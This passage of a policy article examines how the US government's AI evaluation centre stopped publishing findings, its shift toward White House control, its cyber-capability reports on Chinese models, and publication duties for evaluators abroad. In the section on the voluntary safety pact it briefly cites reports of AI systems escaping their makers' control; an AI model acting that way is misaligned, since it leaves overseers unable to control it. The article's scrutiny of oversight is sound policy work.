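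Members of Congress objected within weeks. The Associated Press dates their questions to August, but a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, is dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the administration's security aims and wanted the NSA involved, but he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and that the centre's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid insecure ones.

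Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July, after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). He asked for the specific reasons for both directors' departures, the missing web pages and the halt to publication, and wanted answers by 1 September. The letter refers to reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, although the news coverage in July described a resignation.

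The centre got its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, between mid-August and early October. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) said, citing The Information, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, probably under the same arrangement.

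### What the centre still publishes

NIST lists several publications since the June order, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The publications include guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and items about three Chinese models. On 24 November the centre also released draft advice on measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comments on the draft.

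The list includes no new assessment devoted to an American model, but the centre seldom published one before the halt either. The other model assessments on the list from 2025 and early 2026 concern the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the last one of an American model seems to be the o1 test from 2024. The June order therefore probably did more to prevent future reports on American models than to end a regular series.

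The pause on Chinese models was short. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. The centre found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had about the same hacking ability as Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop working attacks on software, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison.

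This publication makes the security explanation for the halt less convincing. If published results help attackers, a report on GLM-5.2 should worry the government at least as much as one on an American product. An American company can tighten the filters on a model it runs itself, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs it can get around its safeguards. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the centre needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the company may attach conditions, while the centre can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission.

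The centre's next report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out six days later. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The report gives only a combined average for the leading American models, 28.5 steps, and its text does not name the most capable models, which finished in six and seven of ten attempts.

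This shows that Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders. But checking a claim in one American company's system card requires that company's result, which an average doesn't provide.

The centre may also have narrowed what it publishes about Chinese models. Khanna cites reports that the centre's latest evaluations left out tests of whether the models repeat Chinese government propaganda. In its own AI plan, the administration had told the centre to research this and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

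### Closer to the White House

Critics of the new reporting line fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could act in the public's interest. Evaluators may also soften a harsh report without being told to if they know it will go first to officials who want good relations with AI companies.

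Others think the centre could gain more influence, and perhaps more money, by being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the move.

Some evidence suggests that the centre needed the influence. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the model concerned only days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, but that the evaluations apparently had little effect on a decision driven by rival groups of advisers. Officials who work near those advisers would have a better chance of being heard.

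However, a centre with more influence inside the White House could improve the government's decisions without telling outside readers anything new. Cairncross, one of the two people the officials would report to, was reportedly among those who ordered the halt. A detailed report on an American model that contradicted its developer would be good evidence against the critics' view, but the centre hasn't published one since the move.

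### A pact without a monitor

Companies' promises to the federal government are also hard for outsiders to check. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. Without it, outsiders couldn't tell which tests a company had agreed to, so a statement that its model had gone through the process would mean little.

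CAISSI could monitor the pact if it had a written list of promises and access to company records. But AI companies have no legal duty to listen to it, and someone would still have to announce when a company broke a promise.

California could enforce a large developer's promises under the pact, but only if the developer copied them into its published safety framework.

### What Britain and the EU publish

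UK AISI has published far more about named American models. It released findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Companies also publish some of its results. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered, but none that the American centre had found.

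British officials also keep a lot of research private and share it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of it comes out later. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, includes cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and draws on internal tests from 2025. But AISI decides what to release, and readers usually can't tell whether an unpublished result was dangerous, unfinished or dull.

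Even if UK AISI published everything it found, readers wouldn't learn whether training had spoiled a model's written reasoning, because as of May companies weren't telling the institute how they trained their models.

The EU AI Office can demand much more, but it must keep much of what it receives confidential. The AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain. These rules protect the company's information more than the Office's own conclusions, so the Office could probably announce that a model had failed a test without revealing how the company built it, but the Act doesn't require it to announce such results.

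The Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Readers can see from it which companies have the extra duties, but not whether those companies are carrying them out well. It's too early to know how openly the Office will use its enforcement powers.

### Safeguards for publication

Lawmakers could protect government evaluators in several ways. The table shows how much of this protection the three bodies have.

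| Safeguard | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | No | No | Yes, for its powers. A Commission decision created the Office itself |
| Fixed term for the director | No | No | No |
| Duty to publish summaries of its tests | No | No | No, only the list of models with systemic risk |
| Reports to the legislature | No regular duty in law | Through its department's annual report | Yes, the Commission must report on the Office's powers and resources by August 2028 |

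CAISSI's list of jobs isn't in law, so an administration can change it without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law, making it harder to abolish or ignore. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer argues that the bill would give the centre some protection from politics and help it attract staff. But the administration's plan already told the centre to publish tests for propaganda "as appropriate", and a law with the same phrase would leave officials just as free to decide not to publish.

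A fixed term does not always protect an official from dismissal, and a legal duty to publish can do more to keep findings public. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but in August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from the post hours after the bureau published poor employment figures. The law lets a president do this. The bureau still published the next month's figures, which were also poor, on schedule. A separate law requires it to publish employment statistics at least monthly, and it announces the dates in advance.

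A similar duty to publish summaries of AI tests would probably help readers of safety reports the most. Each summary could include the model and version, the danger tested, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, and whether the result supports the developer's claim, but leave out the attack itself. If a flaw had not been fixed, the office could delay the summary but would have to announce the delay.

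At a minimum, an office should publish a list of the models it has tested. Suppose one model in five has a serious weakness, and officials release 90% of reassuring results but only 30% of alarming ones. If readers know that the office tested a model and published nothing, the chance that the model has a serious weakness rises from 20% to 64% (0.14 ÷ 0.22). Without the list, they can't distinguish a withheld result from a test that never happened. If UK AISI published a list, readers could see which of its tested models have no published result.

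Someone also has to check what the office leaves out. To address this problem in companies' reports, Khan recommends standard contents, a fixed schedule, a person to settle disputes over redactions, and a complete copy for a regulator. For a government evaluator, the complete copy could go to a legislative committee, with classified material in a separate annex. Khanna could ask the Commerce Department for answers, but as a member of the minority party he had little power to make it answer. A legal duty to report would apply whichever party controlled the committee.

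Publication matters even more if an evaluator can't stop a release. In June OpenAI proposed that the American centre test every frontier model before release. Khan explains that under this plan the centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The main consequence of a bad result would then be that customers, insurers and legislators heard about it.

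The best objection to a strict duty to publish is that companies choose whether to give UK AISI and CAISI their unreleased models. A company that expected a damaging summary might refuse, and the government would lose its early warning. The EU AI Office faces less of this risk because it can demand access. Britain and the United States could give their evaluators the same right. Until then, they could agree on the contents of the summary with each company before testing begins, and publish the names of the companies that refuse.
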